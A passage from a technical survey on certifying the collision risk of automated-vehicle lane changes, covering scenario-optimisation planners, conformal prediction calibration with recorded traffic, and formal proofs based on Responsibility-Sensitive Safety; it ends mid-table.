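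In every cycle, the planner draws S possible futures, or scenarios, each containing a complete trajectory for every road user. The planner then searches for the best path that avoids the road users in all of them. Most scenarios do not affect the result, because the road users in them stay well clear. A few do, and without them the planner would have chosen a different path. De Groot and colleagues call the number of these scenarios the support, n.

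A path with a small support is trustworthy because the remaining scenarios act almost like an independent test that it has passed. The theory of scenario optimisation turns this into a bound on the path's collision probability:

ε(n) = 1 − [β / (S · C(S, n))]^(1/(S − n))

Here C(S, n) is the number of ways to choose n scenarios from S, and β is the probability that the sampled scenarios give a false bound. De Groot and colleagues chose ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01 and allowed a support of up to nine, which requires 1,237 scenarios. If the support exceeds nine, the planner uses a safe solution from earlier in the same calculation, or slows the robot down if there is none.

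Unbounded distributions are a problem here too, because a sampled pedestrian position will eventually coincide with the robot's, and then no path can avoid a collision. The planner may therefore discard a few extreme scenarios, but it must count them as part of the support and draw more scenarios to compensate.

De Groot and colleagues tested a simulated robot among pedestrians with a planning horizon of four seconds. A planning cycle took 23 milliseconds on average with four pedestrians and 30 with eight. They then checked the plans against 100,000 fresh samples. The riskiest plan had a collision probability of 0.0113 with four pedestrians and 0.0128 with eight, about a quarter of the permitted 0.05. For a simulated car in a town, the calculation took 88 milliseconds on average and 135 at most, which is longer than the 100 milliseconds between replans.

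They warn that computing demands may become excessive for limits of 0.005 or less. According to the formula, for ε = 10⁻⁷ with the same β and support, the planner would need about two billion scenarios in every cycle.

Even that would not be enough, because β also limits the guarantee. The planner draws new scenarios in every cycle, so it risks an unlucky draw each time, whereas a fleet-wide certificate carries a single risk of being wrong. Averaged over draws, the collision probability of a plan can be as high as ε + β. With β = 0.01, the guarantee is therefore no better than about one in a hundred, however small ε is. Reducing β requires relatively few extra scenarios. With β = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 9 × 10⁻⁸, which add up to 10⁻⁷, the number of scenarios rises only to about 2.5 billion.

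A planner could avoid most of this sampling by choosing the path first and then testing it on fresh samples. If the fixed path has no collision in any of about 46 million samples, its risk is below 10⁻⁷ with 99 per cent confidence. That is still far more samples than the few thousand that fit into a planning cycle today.

Safe Horizon MPC also requires that the distribution of other people's movements not depend on the path the planner chooses. This is a limitation for lane changes, because the driver behind brakes in response to the automated car moving in front of him. The planner can include reactions to the current situation, but it cannot compare how he would respond to different paths.

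### Risk per step, per plan and per manoeuvre

Many planners apply the chance constraint to each time step separately. For example, *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of hitting any obstacle at each step. This is weaker than applying the same limit to the collision probability of the whole plan, because the risks of 60 steps at 10⁻⁷ each can add up to 6 × 10⁻⁶.

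De Groot and colleagues measured the difference. Their comparison planner assumed Gaussian errors and applied its limit separately to each of 20 time steps and each pedestrian. The table shows the highest collision probability of any whole plan.

| Planner and limit | 4 pedestrians | 8 pedestrians | 8 pedestrians who may cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 5% per step and pedestrian | 12.7% | 23.1% | 33.5% |
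| Gaussian, 0.25% per step and pedestrian | 0.69% | 1.40% | 2.15% |
| Gaussian, 0.031% per step and pedestrian | not tested | 0.16% | 0.28% |
| Safe Horizon MPC, 5% per plan | 1.13% | 1.28% | 1.26% |

A limit of 5 per cent per step allowed plans with a one-in-three chance of collision. Dividing the 5 per cent among all steps and all eight pedestrians (the 0.031 per cent row) guaranteed, by the union bound, that the chance of collision over the whole plan was at most 5 per cent, but it made the robot very cautious. With eight pedestrians who kept their direction, the robot took 18.3 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 15.6 seconds under Safe Horizon MPC.

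The union bound also gets looser as the time steps get shorter. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) compares the sum of the step risks with the true risk of the same path. As the number of points on the path grows, the sum passes 1 and keeps rising. Treating the steps as independent and multiplying their survival probabilities gives an estimated collision probability that rises to 1.

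Using fewer points creates the opposite problem, because a method that checks only certain moments can miss a collision between them. Its result is therefore not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the true probability, as *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) points out. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, a gap shrinks by 1.1 metres in a tenth of a second, and a fixed extra margin can cover this. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) offers a more precise method, which adds up the probability of entering a collision during each interval. A car that stays in a dangerous position therefore counts only once, when it gets there.

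Some researchers prefer to limit the collision probability at each step instead of over the whole path. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2023), in *Safe Motion Planning with Environment Uncertainty*, argue that summing the probabilities over a path is too conservative and that planners should check each position on its own. *Scenario-Based Trajectory Optimization in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (de Groot, Brito and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier planner with limits per step. It keeps the next few actions safe and replans frequently, reconsidering later risks as they come closer. This is a sensible way to control a robot, but it does not produce a failure probability per lane change, and de Groot and colleagues say that their method cannot give a non-conservative bound for the full plan.

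A claim per manoeuvre must cover the probability of a failure at any time, with any road user, from the start of the lane change to its end. A whole-plan bound comes closest, but it covers only one of the 60 or so plans that the vehicle makes during a lane change, and each new plan starts with a fresh allowance of risk. In the tests of Safe Horizon MPC with crossing pedestrians, each run lasted about 18 seconds and contained some 360 plans. No plan had a collision probability above 1.26 per cent, yet there were three collisions. They happened when a pedestrian turned towards the robot, the predictions changed abruptly and the planner could find no acceptable path.

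One solution is to calculate the risk of the complete lane change before it begins, including the option of aborting it, and to switch to a new plan only if the new plan is no riskier than continuing with the old one. With exact risks and consistent predictions, the first bound then holds for the whole manoeuvre. With only upper bounds, the comparison is less certain, because the plan with the smaller upper bound may not have the smaller risk. The planning horizon would also have to cover the whole lane change, and the four-second horizon in these tests is shorter than the average human lane change of 6.3 seconds.

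### The tail at one in ten million

In the motorway example, the radar measures a gap of 60 metres to the car behind, and the smallest acceptable gap is about 42 metres. The lane change fails if the true gap is at least 18 metres shorter than measured. Suppose the speeds are known exactly and the error in the measured gap averages zero. How small must the error's standard deviation be for the failure probability to stay below 10⁻⁷?

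For a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, the margin must be about 5.2 standard deviations if the error is Gaussian, so a standard deviation of 3.5 metres is enough. If only the mean and variance are known, the planner has to use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution and bounds the probability that an error exceeds k standard deviations in one direction by 1/(1 + k²). The margin must then be about 3,160 standard deviations, so the standard deviation can be at most 6 millimetres.

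The table adds two distributions with heavier tails than the Gaussian, meaning that large errors are more common.

| Assumption about the error | Margin for 5% | Margin for 0.1% | Margin for 10⁻⁷ | Largest standard deviation for 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.6 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5 m |
| Laplace | 1.6 | 4.4 | 10.9 | 1.7 m |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 1.5 | 5.1 | 52 | 0.34 m |
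| Mean and variance only (Cantelli) | 4.4 | 32 | 3,160 | 6 mm |

(Margins are in standard deviations.)

When the collision probability limit is 5 per cent, as in most of the experiments above, the three named distributions require almost the same margin, so a developer could use any of them. At 10⁻⁷ their margins differ by a factor of ten, and the margin depends much more on the assumed tail than on the measured spread of the errors.

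A simple sensor can reach Cantelli's figure, even though the figure looks absurd. Suppose a radar is perfect except that once in ten million readings it reports a gap that is 18 metres too long. Its errors have a standard deviation of only 6 millimetres, so it would do extremely well in an ordinary accuracy test, but it causes failures at exactly the target rate.

The requirement on speed is even stricter. If the gap is exactly 60 metres, the lane change fails if the approaching car is travelling at about 142 km/h instead of 130. The standard deviation of the speed error can then be at most 2.4 km/h if the error is Gaussian, or 0.004 km/h if the bound comes from Cantelli's inequality. In practice, errors in the gap and the speed occur together and reduce the same margin.

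The Gaussian is well justified in the middle of the distribution, where many small independent errors add up. Errors far out in the tail have different causes, such as a radar reflection mistaken for a car, tracking software that confuses two vehicles, or a driver who accelerates out of spite. If such an event causes a failure once in a million lane changes, that alone is ten times the target rate, and the Gaussian calculation does not account for it. Developers can use recorded data to correct a prediction model, but a few thousand recordings provide almost no information about errors this rare.

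### Richer prediction models

Recent prediction models can represent several distinct behaviours instead of a spread around one forecast. The planner in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* accepts maps of where each obstacle may be, which can have several peaks. It assumes that the obstacles move independently given these maps. This is doubtful on a busy motorway, because a car that brakes usually makes the one behind it brake too.

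*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* takes another approach and limits the uncertainty to the decisions of other drivers. If the driver behind can only yield, hold his speed or accelerate, the chance constraint becomes much easier to handle. But if the lane change is unsafe whenever he accelerates, the planner can make it only if he is known to accelerate less than once in ten million times. Otherwise, it must choose a gap that is safe even if he does.

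Diffusion models learn from recorded trajectories how to turn random noise, step by step, into realistic movement, and can produce many different futures for the same scene. Each future takes a separate run of the model, so estimating risk from hundreds of them is slow. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (Xue, Kam and colleagues, 2026) replaces the repeated runs with a small additional network. For each likely trajectory, the network estimates how quickly the probability falls on either side and uses this to set the width of a Gaussian "tube" around the trajectory. The whole prediction takes about 13 milliseconds, including less than one for the tubes.

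In simulated corridors, a robot that used these tubes reached its goal without a collision in 100 per cent of runs with three pedestrians and 92 per cent with twelve. With nine pedestrians, it succeeded in 93 per cent of runs, but in only 86 per cent when the researchers did not use held-out data to make a final correction to the tubes' width. The robot weighed collision risk against other factors and had no fixed limit on that risk.

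These results are good for a crowded corridor, but the tubes are not reliable evidence about the tail of the distribution. Their width is based on the distribution's shape near its peak, which the Gaussian form extends outwards. A limit of 10⁻⁷ depends on the probability five standard deviations from the peak, where the training data may have no examples. Xue and colleagues also note that the tubes may be wrong if the training data cover too little or the diffusion model fails to learn a separate behaviour. If the model misses a behaviour that makes one in 10,000 lane changes unsafe, the true risk is at least 1,000 times the limit, whatever the planner calculates.

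Diffusion models can also choose the vehicle's own path. *BridgeGuard* (2026) steers such a planner away from obstacles with a second network, which estimates the distance to them over the coming seconds. This raised the success rate of a version of DiffusionDrive, an existing planner, from 58 to 74 per cent. The paper proves that the final path is safe under certain conditions, but the proof assumes a continuous-time process and a correct distance function. It does not directly extend to the learned distances and separate correction steps that the planner uses.

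## Calibrating predictions of other road users with recorded data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for bounding a prediction model's errors. A developer measures how far the model's forecasts missed in recorded traffic, and the planner leaves that much room around each new forecast. The bound holds for any model and any distribution of errors, including heavy-tailed distributions, for which a Gaussian calculation fails. A poor model only makes the safety margin wider. However, the recordings must come from the same kind of traffic the vehicle will meet, and the bound holds only on average over that traffic.

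### From recorded errors to a safety margin

For the motorway lane change, the developer would collect N recordings in which a car approaches from behind while another vehicle moves in ahead of it. The prediction model must not have trained on these recordings. In each one, it forecasts the approaching car's path for the whole lane change, and the developer notes the largest distance at any moment between the forecast and the car's actual position. This distance is the recording's score. The developer then sorts the scores and picks the k-th smallest, where

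k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and α is the permitted failure probability. This score becomes the radius of a tube around every new forecast. If the planner keeps its path outside the tube, the approaching car can reach it only by leaving the tube, which happens with probability at most α.

Suppose 20 recordings have these invented scores, in metres:

0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.1, 3.4, 3.8, 4.1, 4.5, 5.0, 5.6, 6.3, 7.4, 9.2, 14.0

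For α = 0.1, k is 18.9 rounded up, so the radius is the 19th score, 9.2 metres. For α = 0.05, it is the 20th score, 14 metres. The gap in the motorway example has 18 metres to spare, so if a position error only shortens the gap, the lane change is acceptable at both levels. For α = 0.04, k is 21, but there are only 20 scores, so the radius is infinite and the planner has to stay in its lane.

The proof starts from the fact that a new score is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the old ones (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*). With 21 scores in all, the new one is among the lowest 19 with probability 19/21, or 90.5 per cent, in which case it is no larger than 9.2 metres.

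This argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent recordings from one fixed distribution meet this condition. It fails if the recordings were made in summer and the lane change happens in winter, or if 20 recordings come from one traffic jam and the lane change happens on another day.

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) used the method to plan a car's path through an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. They allowed a failure probability of 5 per cent per run and had 1,500 recordings for calibration. They calibrated each time step separately, rather than scoring the largest error in each recording, and divided the 5 per cent among 30 steps. The formula then gives the second-largest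 of the 1,500 errors at each step. The car came too close to a pedestrian in one of 100 test runs, which is just enough to support a 5 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence.

Their guarantee covers a whole series of replanned paths, unlike the chance constraints in the previous section. But it requires the planner to find an acceptable path at every step, and in the CARLA test they softened the safety constraint to ensure this. They also had too few recordings to cover all 60 steps of the 30-second run.

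A developer can also calibrate the planner's clearance directly. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, score how much the planner overestimated the clearance of the path it chose. They score the chosen path because a planner that compares many paths tends to choose one whose clearance it has overestimated. Moments from the same drive resemble each other, so Chang and Ahmed treat each driving session as a single data point and use its worst score.

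The method was tested on 300 sessions from the nuPlan driving dataset, with a permitted failure probability of 10 per cent. When the planner relied on a single forecast, it had to subtract 1.43 metres from its predicted clearance and could certify 68.7 per cent of the chosen paths as collision-free. When it rated paths by the worst of several sampled futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the certified share rose to 87.3 per cent. The certified clearance held in 93.3 to 96.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the version. The calibration makes the bound valid, and better forecasts increase the share of paths the planner can certify.

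### The number of recordings

The k-th smallest score exists only if k is at most N, which requires

N ≥ 1/α − 1.

For α = 10⁻⁷, calibration requires 9,999,999 recordings. Calibrating 60 time steps separately, as Lindemann and colleagues did for 30, would raise this to about 600 million.

Ten million recordings guarantee the target of α = 10⁻⁷ only on average over the possible sets of recordings. With N = 9,999,999 recordings, the radius is the largest error in the set. The probability that the set contains none of the worst one in ten million cases is (1 − α)^N, or about 37 per cent, and the radius is then too small for the target. To be 95 per cent confident that the radius is large enough, the developer has to reduce this probability to 5 per cent, which takes about 3/α recordings, or 30 million.

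Some published methods use a looser formula. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, obtain a guarantee with confidence 1 − δ by replacing α with

α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N).

With α = 0.1, 95 per cent confidence and 1,000 recordings, this subtracts only 0.039 from α. But the result must not be negative, and for α = 10⁻⁷ that requires about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ recordings.

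The table shows the smallest number of recordings that gives a finite radius.

| Permitted failure probability | Average guarantee | 95% confidence, binomial argument | 95% confidence, looser formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9,999,999 | 30 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |

At the human rate of about 22 lane changes an hour, a thousand cars driving without pause would make 30 million lane changes in about two months. A million cars would need almost 800 years to make 1.5 × 10¹⁴. The looser formula is therefore useless at this target, but the binomial argument gives the same kind of guarantee from an amount of data a large fleet could collect.

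The radius is a bigger obstacle than the number of recordings. Even with 30 million recordings, the radius equals the largest prediction error in the set, and the motorway example has only 18 metres to spare. A single recording of a spiteful driver or a tracking error could push the radius past that margin, and the planner would then refuse this lane change every time. More recordings would help only if errors that large are rarer than one in ten million. Conformal prediction replaces an assumption about the tail of the distribution with a measurement of it, and the measured errors may well be too large for the planner to allow the manoeuvre.

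The experiments described in this section all permit failure probabilities between 5 and 15 per cent, which are 500,000 to 1.5 million times the target.

### Guarantees for individual situations

The 9.2-metre tube fails for at most one approaching car in ten on average, but it could fail for half of them on rainy nights. A guarantee for each situation would prevent this, but Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can provide a useful one without assumptions about the distribution of the data. Barber and colleagues restate the result by showing that if a method guarantees coverage in almost every situation, under every possible distribution, its prediction intervals have infinite expected length in almost every situation that does not recur exactly.

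A gap of exactly 60 metres, a speed of exactly 130 km/h and a particular density of spray never occur together twice. Drivers in that exact situation might behave quite differently from drivers in almost identical ones, and no finite set of recordings can rule this out unless the developer also assumes that behaviour changes gradually from one situation to the next. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still lists this among the field's fundamental limits, along with similar results for estimating an average outcome in each situation.

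Barber and colleagues also examine a weaker guarantee, that the failure probability is at most α within every group of situations that makes up at least a share s of the total. A developer can get this guarantee by calibrating at the stricter level αs. Even if all the failures fell into one group with share s, the failure probability within that group would be at most αs/s = α. They prove that no method can do much better. To protect every group that makes up at least 1 per cent of lane changes at 10⁻⁷, the developer would have to calibrate at 10⁻⁹, which would take a billion recordings and probably produce an enormous tube.

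Choosing a few groups in advance, such as dry days and rainy nights, and calibrating each one separately is more practical. Each group then needs its own ten million recordings for an average guarantee at the target. If rainy nights make up 1 per cent of lane changes, the fleet would have to record a billion lane changes to get ten million on rainy nights, unless the developer deliberately sends cars out then. Separate calibration lets the tube stay narrow on dry days, but the bound is still an average within each group.

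The groups can also consist of situations similar to the current one. According to Barber and colleagues, this can work if the description of a situation is simple relative to the number of recordings, but it can fail if the description has more than about twice as many features as there are recordings. A description based on gap, speed and visibility is simple enough, but a raw camera image may not be, because it contains millions of numbers.

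*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of grouping. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, takes a camera image with the planned path drawn on it and predicts whether the path will lead to a collision within 2.5 seconds. The method calibrates safe and unsafe paths separately and gives more weight to recordings of similar scenes. The target was to flag 90 per cent of the unsafe paths in the CARLA simulator.

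| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two models without calibration | 4.6% and 39.1% | 0.3% and 1.9% |
| Calibrated for unsafe paths, all scenes equal | 77.5% and 80.5% | 27.7% and 30.4% |
| Calibrated for unsafe paths, similar scenes weighted | 89.6% and 88.4% | 51.8% and 44.5% |

The improvement is large, but a monitor that flags about half of all safe paths as unsafe would make a car almost unusable. With exchangeable data, the version in the middle row should have reached 90 per cent, but the test scenarios differed from those used for calibration. The 40,455 images came from only 30 scenarios, so the calibration used far less independent evidence than the number of images suggests. Weighting similar scenes brought the result close to the target in this test, though Marques and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to its weighting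 settings.

### When the plan changes the traffic

We have assumed so far that the vehicle's plan does not affect other road users. Lindemann and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and consider it approximately true for a car that drives so cautiously that pedestrians don't change their behaviour. It is false for a lane change into a tight gap, because the driver behind has to make room.

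Calibration is circular because the tube's radius affects the plan, and the plan affects how drivers react. Suppose the recordings come from cautious lane changes, to which drivers hardly react. The prediction errors are small, so the tube is narrow and the planner accepts tighter gaps. Drivers then brake or accelerate more sharply, and the old recordings no longer describe them. Recalibrating with new recordings changes the radius, which changes the plan and the drivers' reactions again.

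A wider safety margin can make a controller less safe. In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) construct a simple system whose learned model has the direction of the controls' effect backwards. Every calibration run is safe, because the controller used for those runs happens to push the right way. The developer measures the model's error in these runs and gives a new controller a margin of that size. Near the boundary of the safe region, the new controller pushes hard in the direction the model indicates, which drives the system out of the region, and a larger margin drives it out faster.

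The 2025 method by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues breaks the circle by changing the plan in small, controlled steps. The vehicle starts with a radius large enough to be safe and carries out its plan many times. From these runs, the developer calculates a new radius q, which is valid for the plan just driven but not for the next one. To extend it, they assume that the other road user's reactions are Lipschitz continuous: if the vehicle's controls change by some amount, the other person's path changes by at most β times that amount. The next radius r′ must then satisfy

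r′ ≥ q + β × (change in the plan).

The change in the plan itself depends on r′, so the planner has to search for the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality. A faster version assumes that the plan changes by at most L times the change in radius. With κ = βL below 1 and q no larger than the current radius r, the next radius is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ).

For example, if r = 2 metres, q = 0.8 metres and κ = 0.3, the radius falls to 1.08 metres rather than directly to 0.8 metres. The safety guarantee holds in each round for κ < 1, but the proof that the radius settles requires κ < 1/3.

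They tested the method on a simulated car passing a pedestrian who moves away from it, and deliberately left this reaction out of the forecast. With a permitted failure probability of 10 per cent and 1,000 runs per round, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres, while the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed inside the tube remained at the required 90 per cent. When they recalibrated without the β term, that share dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds. It also fell sharply when they calibrated only once, which gave a radius of about 0.54 metres.

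The pedestrian left the tube by moving away from the car, which was not necessarily dangerous. A driver who speeds up to close a gap moves towards it. Such a driver may also break the Lipschitz assumption, since a slightly later lane change can make the driver accelerate instead of yielding. Even if the assumption holds, β can become very large over a long manoeuvre. If a disturbance to the other driver's path can grow by 10 per cent per time step, its accumulated effect over 60 steps is about 3,000 times that of a single step.

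The greatest difficulty for a certificate is that the method assumes the first radius already meets the target. For a target of 10⁻⁷, the developer would have to prove that a cautious planner meets it before using the method to make the planner less cautious. Each round also carries a risk of an unlucky sample. At 5 per cent per round, these risks can add up to 100 per cent after 20 rounds, which leaves no guarantee that all the radii were valid. The tests also repeat the same scene hundreds of times, which is not possible on a motorway.

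Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, use a simpler scheme, with no β term to protect the next round. They calibrate the margin, drive with it, recalibrate, and move only part of the way to each new value. The guarantee applies only once the process reaches a fixed point, where the margin no longer changes other people's behaviour. They prove that the process reaches this point if small changes in behaviour cause even smaller changes in the next round.

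The simulations had two or three vehicles that avoided each other. Up to 15 per cent of positions were allowed to fall outside the predicted regions with two vehicles, and up to 10 per cent with three.

| Method | Outside region, 2 vehicles | Collisions | Successful runs | Outside region, 3 vehicles | Collisions | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | – | 43% | 57% | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
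| Calibrated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with retrained prediction model | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

Calibrating once made the vehicle too cautious with two vehicles, sometimes getting it stuck, and far too optimistic with three. A developer therefore cannot assume that errors from using old recordings will only make the vehicle more cautious. Repeated calibration came much closer to the permitted level but narrowly missed it with three vehicles. The fixed point was also unstable in that case. The margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, so a certificate valid only at the fixed point would have lapsed without any change to the software.

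### Changes in weather, traffic and habits

Traffic also changes for reasons unrelated to the vehicle. Adaptive conformal prediction widens the tube around a predicted path after a miss and narrows it after a success. This controls the share of misses over time but does not bound the probability that the next lane change fails. Weighted methods give more influence to recordings that resemble current conditions, but the developer has to estimate how common each situation is on the road relative to the recordings.

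*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces old recordings with synthetic ones. The vehicle measures a feature of its surroundings, such as traffic density or visibility, and a diffusion model generates prediction errors typical of those conditions. The planner calculates a radius from these errors and enlarges it to allow for the difference between synthetic and real data.

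The tests used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents and a permitted failure probability of 10 per cent. Across ten environments with different movement patterns, five of which the diffusion model had not seen in training, the enlarged tubes kept the vehicle almost perfectly safe and met the 90 per cent target. Calibration with old data led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle followed its first plan to the end, and to fewer when it replanned. Generating 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors raised the computing time per step from 42 milliseconds to as much as half a second, which is too slow for a planner that revises its path ten times a second.

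Synthetic data are easy enough to produce that a developer could conceivably generate ten million samples in advance. The difficulty is allowing for the difference between synthetic and real traffic, which Rahaman and colleagues estimate from a small amount of real data or from similar environments. Such a small amount of real data would almost certainly not include a rare, dangerous behaviour that the diffusion model never generates. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by the vehicle's own driving to future work.

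## Proving a manoeuvre safe under stated assumptions

A formal proof can show that a manoeuvre never fails as long as certain assumptions hold, for example that the driver behind reacts within one second. If A stands for all of these assumptions together, a failure can only happen when A is false, so

P(failure) ≤ P(A is false).

Calibration replaces assumptions about other drivers with recordings, whereas a proof states the assumptions explicitly and shows that the manoeuvre is safe if they hold. The developer then has to measure only how often the assumptions fail. A proof also covers every decision throughout a lane change, so the developer does not have to divide the permitted risk among 60 planning cycles. The difficulty is that the assumptions usually include accurate sensors, working brakes and reasonable behaviour by everyone nearby.

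### The safe distance in RSS

Many of these proofs use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the self-driving technology company Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) aim for a car that never causes an accident, because nobody can prove that a car will never be in one. A car with other vehicles on all sides cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, and a car that avoided such situations would have to stay parked. Under RSS, a car should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It should take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

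For one car following another, the first of these rules becomes a minimum distance. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates until it reacts and then brakes only moderately. The safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car, ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the least it then brakes, and B is the most the front car brakes. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before reacting, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the front car. Because b is smaller than B, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so the proof only has to check those two moments.

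*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The table applies them to the motorway example and adds a reaction time of one second because the driver behind is human.

| Situation | Safe distance, 0.3 s reaction | Safe distance, 1 s reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Following the lorry, both at 90 km/h | 50 m | 78 m |
| Moving in at 90 km/h ahead of a car doing 130 | 140 m | 180 m |
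| Moving in at 130 km/h ahead of a car doing 130 | 98 m | 137 m |

The 60-metre gap is far shorter than the RSS distance, although it exceeds the 42 metres needed so that nobody has to brake harder than 3 m/s². The 42-metre figure assumes that the automated car holds its speed after moving in, whereas the RSS distance also covers an emergency stop straight afterwards. With a 60-metre gap, such a stop would force the driver behind to brake at more than 10 m/s², about the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road.

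The larger distance is therefore reasonable, but it leaves few opportunities to change lanes. Human lane changes become more frequent as density rises to 10 to 12 vehicles per kilometre of lane, at which point vehicles are on average 83 to 100 metres apart. A car that had to leave 140 or 180 metres behind it, plus a safe distance in front, would rarely find a large enough gap at that density.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following the distance rule never runs into the one in front. The car may start driving only when the gap is safe, and a collision cannot happen unless the gap first becomes unsafe. When the gap shrinks to the safe distance, the car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe-distance formula ensures that it cannot hit the front car during this time. Afterwards it is either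 at a safe distance or standing still until the gap is safe, and the same argument applies again, so the proof holds for a drive of any length.

The car applies the rule to each neighbouring vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works because the rule never requires the car to speed up. If the car also had to accelerate away from a vehicle approaching from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

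The guarantee fails if the vehicle in front brakes harder than B. A larger B makes this less likely but increases the required following distance. If B were infinite, the car would have to treat the lorry as stationary and stay 90 metres behind it instead of 50. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

### From one rule to a whole manoeuvre

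A lane change involves several vehicles and a goal, so one distance rule is not enough. A car that only keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead may never get into a position to change lanes. Goal-aware RSS adds a guarantee that the manoeuvre achieves its goal.

Its proofs use a logic called dFHL, which Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, describe and extend. It builds on Hoare logic, a method for proving computer programs correct, and adds differential equations for the movement of vehicles. A statement in dFHL has the form

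{P} α {Q} : S.

If the condition P holds at the start, then the driving program α finishes, Q holds at the end, and S holds the whole time. For a lane change, P could describe the gaps and speeds, Q could be that the car is in the new lane, and S that it keeps safe distances. Such statements can be joined, so if one program leads from P to Q and another from Q to R, running them in sequence leads from P to R.

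The main example is an emergency stop, in which a car in the first of three lanes has to merge into the second, move on to the hard shoulder and stop at a given place. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024) set out the four steps in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, and the proof covers them in reverse order.

The last step is to stop at the target. A car already on the shoulder can do this if the remaining distance is at least v²/(2b). At 14 m/s, with braking at 4 m/s², that is 24.5 metres. If the target is 80 metres away, the car drives on for about four seconds and then brakes.

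The step before, the move from the second lane to the shoulder, must leave the car able to stop, so its starting condition includes the same stopping distance. The car must also be travelling no faster than the vehicle ahead in the second lane and be at a safe distance from it. The move into the second lane has a similar condition, which also covers the vehicle ahead in the first lane.

By the end of the first step, which prepares for the merge, the car must match the speed of the vehicle ahead in the second lane and be a safe distance from both that vehicle and the one behind. The car may have to accelerate to make enough space behind it, but then it could be going too fast to stop at the target. Working backwards exposes this conflict before the manoeuvre begins and gives a condition on current positions and speeds that the car can check immediately. The condition has separate cases for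 merging ahead of or behind a particular vehicle.

The proof assumes that all other vehicles hold a constant speed within the legal limits. For the motorway lane change, this assumption is false from the outset, because a driver doing 130 km/h behind a car doing 90 km/h has to slow down. P(A is false) is then close to 1, so the bound is useless. The proof also simplifies steering by modelling the car as in one lane, in two lanes at once, or in the next lane, without its sideways speed.

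### Turning across an oncoming car

Deriving each condition by hand is slow, especially when vehicles react to each other. Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, automated the derivation for a car turning across the path of an oncoming one. They model each car separately, with its position, speed and reaction time, and a program combines the two models. The program marks every state in which both cars occupy the crossing area as unsafe, then works backwards to find starting positions and speeds from which braking as hard as possible always avoids such a state. The researchers gave the program a few simple hints, and the calculation took a couple of minutes.

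The oncoming car may accelerate, brake or hold its speed until it sees the turning car in the crossing area, and must then react and brake. Both cars must stay in their lanes. The proof tracks the fastest and slowest behaviour the assumptions allow, which covers everything in between.

Haydon and colleagues tested the condition on 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds. They simulated eight behaviours of the oncoming car for each combination, for a total of 23,328 runs.

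| | Condition met | Condition not met |
|---|---|---|
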